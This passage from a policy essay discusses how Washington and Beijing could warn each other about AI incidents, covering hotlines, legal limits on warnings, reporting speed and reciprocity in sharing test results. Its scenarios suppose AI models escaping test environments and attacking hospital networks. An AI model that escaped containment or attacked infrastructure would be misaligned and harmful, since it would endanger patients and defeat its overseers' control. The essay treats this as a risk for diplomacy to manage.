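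Some calls have worked. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, reached his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States wasn't about to attack. The Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, carried messages between the two governments during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war. Its operators sent each other test messages every hour, so each side knew the line worked and someone was at the other end.

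The closest precedent is the dialogue on cybercrime, with its own hotline, that Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to in 2015. The dialogue lapsed within a few years as relations worsened.

### Whether a warning would be legal

Suppose an American model escapes from a test and starts attacking a hospital network in Shanghai, or a Chinese model does the same in Chicago. The table shows what the government at fault could lawfully put in a warning.

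| Content of the warning | From Washington | From Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent is attacking your hospital | Allowed unless classified, and officials can clear it | Allowed, or officials can authorise it if they have made the incident secret |
| How to detect and block the attack | Allowed, particularly if it goes to the people repairing the network | Allowed with official approval |
| Which company's model did it | Safest with the company's consent | Officials decide |
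| The working attack code | May need export clearance unless it goes to the repairers | Probably needs special authorisation |
| How the model did in earlier tests | Needs the company's consent, and declassification if the result is secret | Needs official approval |

The first two rows contain nearly everything the hospital needs, and both governments can share that information without changing any law. A warning that left out the attack code and the company's name would still protect the hospital. The rules would mainly cause problems later, when the victim's government asked for a full explanation and wanted to check it.

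Time is a bigger problem. The fastest Zero Energy attack took little more than five hours. Chinese operators must report serious incidents within hours, so the Chinese government might know in time to pass on a warning. Under California's law, an American company has up to a day to warn an authority even when lives are at stake, and a state authority would then have to alert the federal government. China may therefore have better information to send, despite its stricter secrecy rules. An American company would do best to call the hospital directly.

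### Equal items or equal value

Bessent said in November that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. For information about AI, reciprocity could mean that both sides hand over the same items or items of similar value.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country opened one test site and measured one explosion, so the exchange was equal and nobody had to put a value on the items. That works when both sides have the same thing to show. An exchange of test results for dangerous biological abilities wouldn't meet this condition today, because leading American companies run such tests and Chinese companies have published almost none. A strict rule of equal items would rule out the exchange until Chinese developers had done the testing, though it might also give them a reason to start.

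In principle, the two sides could trade different kinds of information of equal value, since Chinese companies publish more model weights and training methods and American companies publish more about safety tests. But Chinese negotiators could hardly offer open weights in a trade, because anyone can already download them. The two governments would also have to agree on the value of test results, while each suspected the other of exaggerating the value of its own. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, has doubts about arms control for AI, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. The same lack of data would make it hard to judge whether an exchange was equal.

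Some disclosures benefit the side that makes them even if it gets nothing back. The United States got no Soviet lock designs in return for its own, but it still gained, because Soviet weapons that nobody could fire by accident made Americans safer. An American company that tells Chinese developers how a model escaped its test environment also gains, because a Chinese model that stays contained won't attack American hospitals.

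Incident warnings need a different kind of equality, in which both governments accept the same duty and send as many warnings as their accidents require. The United States would probably send more at first, because American developers have more capable models and run more tests of those models' ability to break into networks. An American official might take China's silence for cheating, and a Chinese official might take the many American warnings for proof that the United States had lost control. A regular message saying that there was nothing to report would help a little, because a government would then have to lie to hide an accident, rather than just stay quiet.
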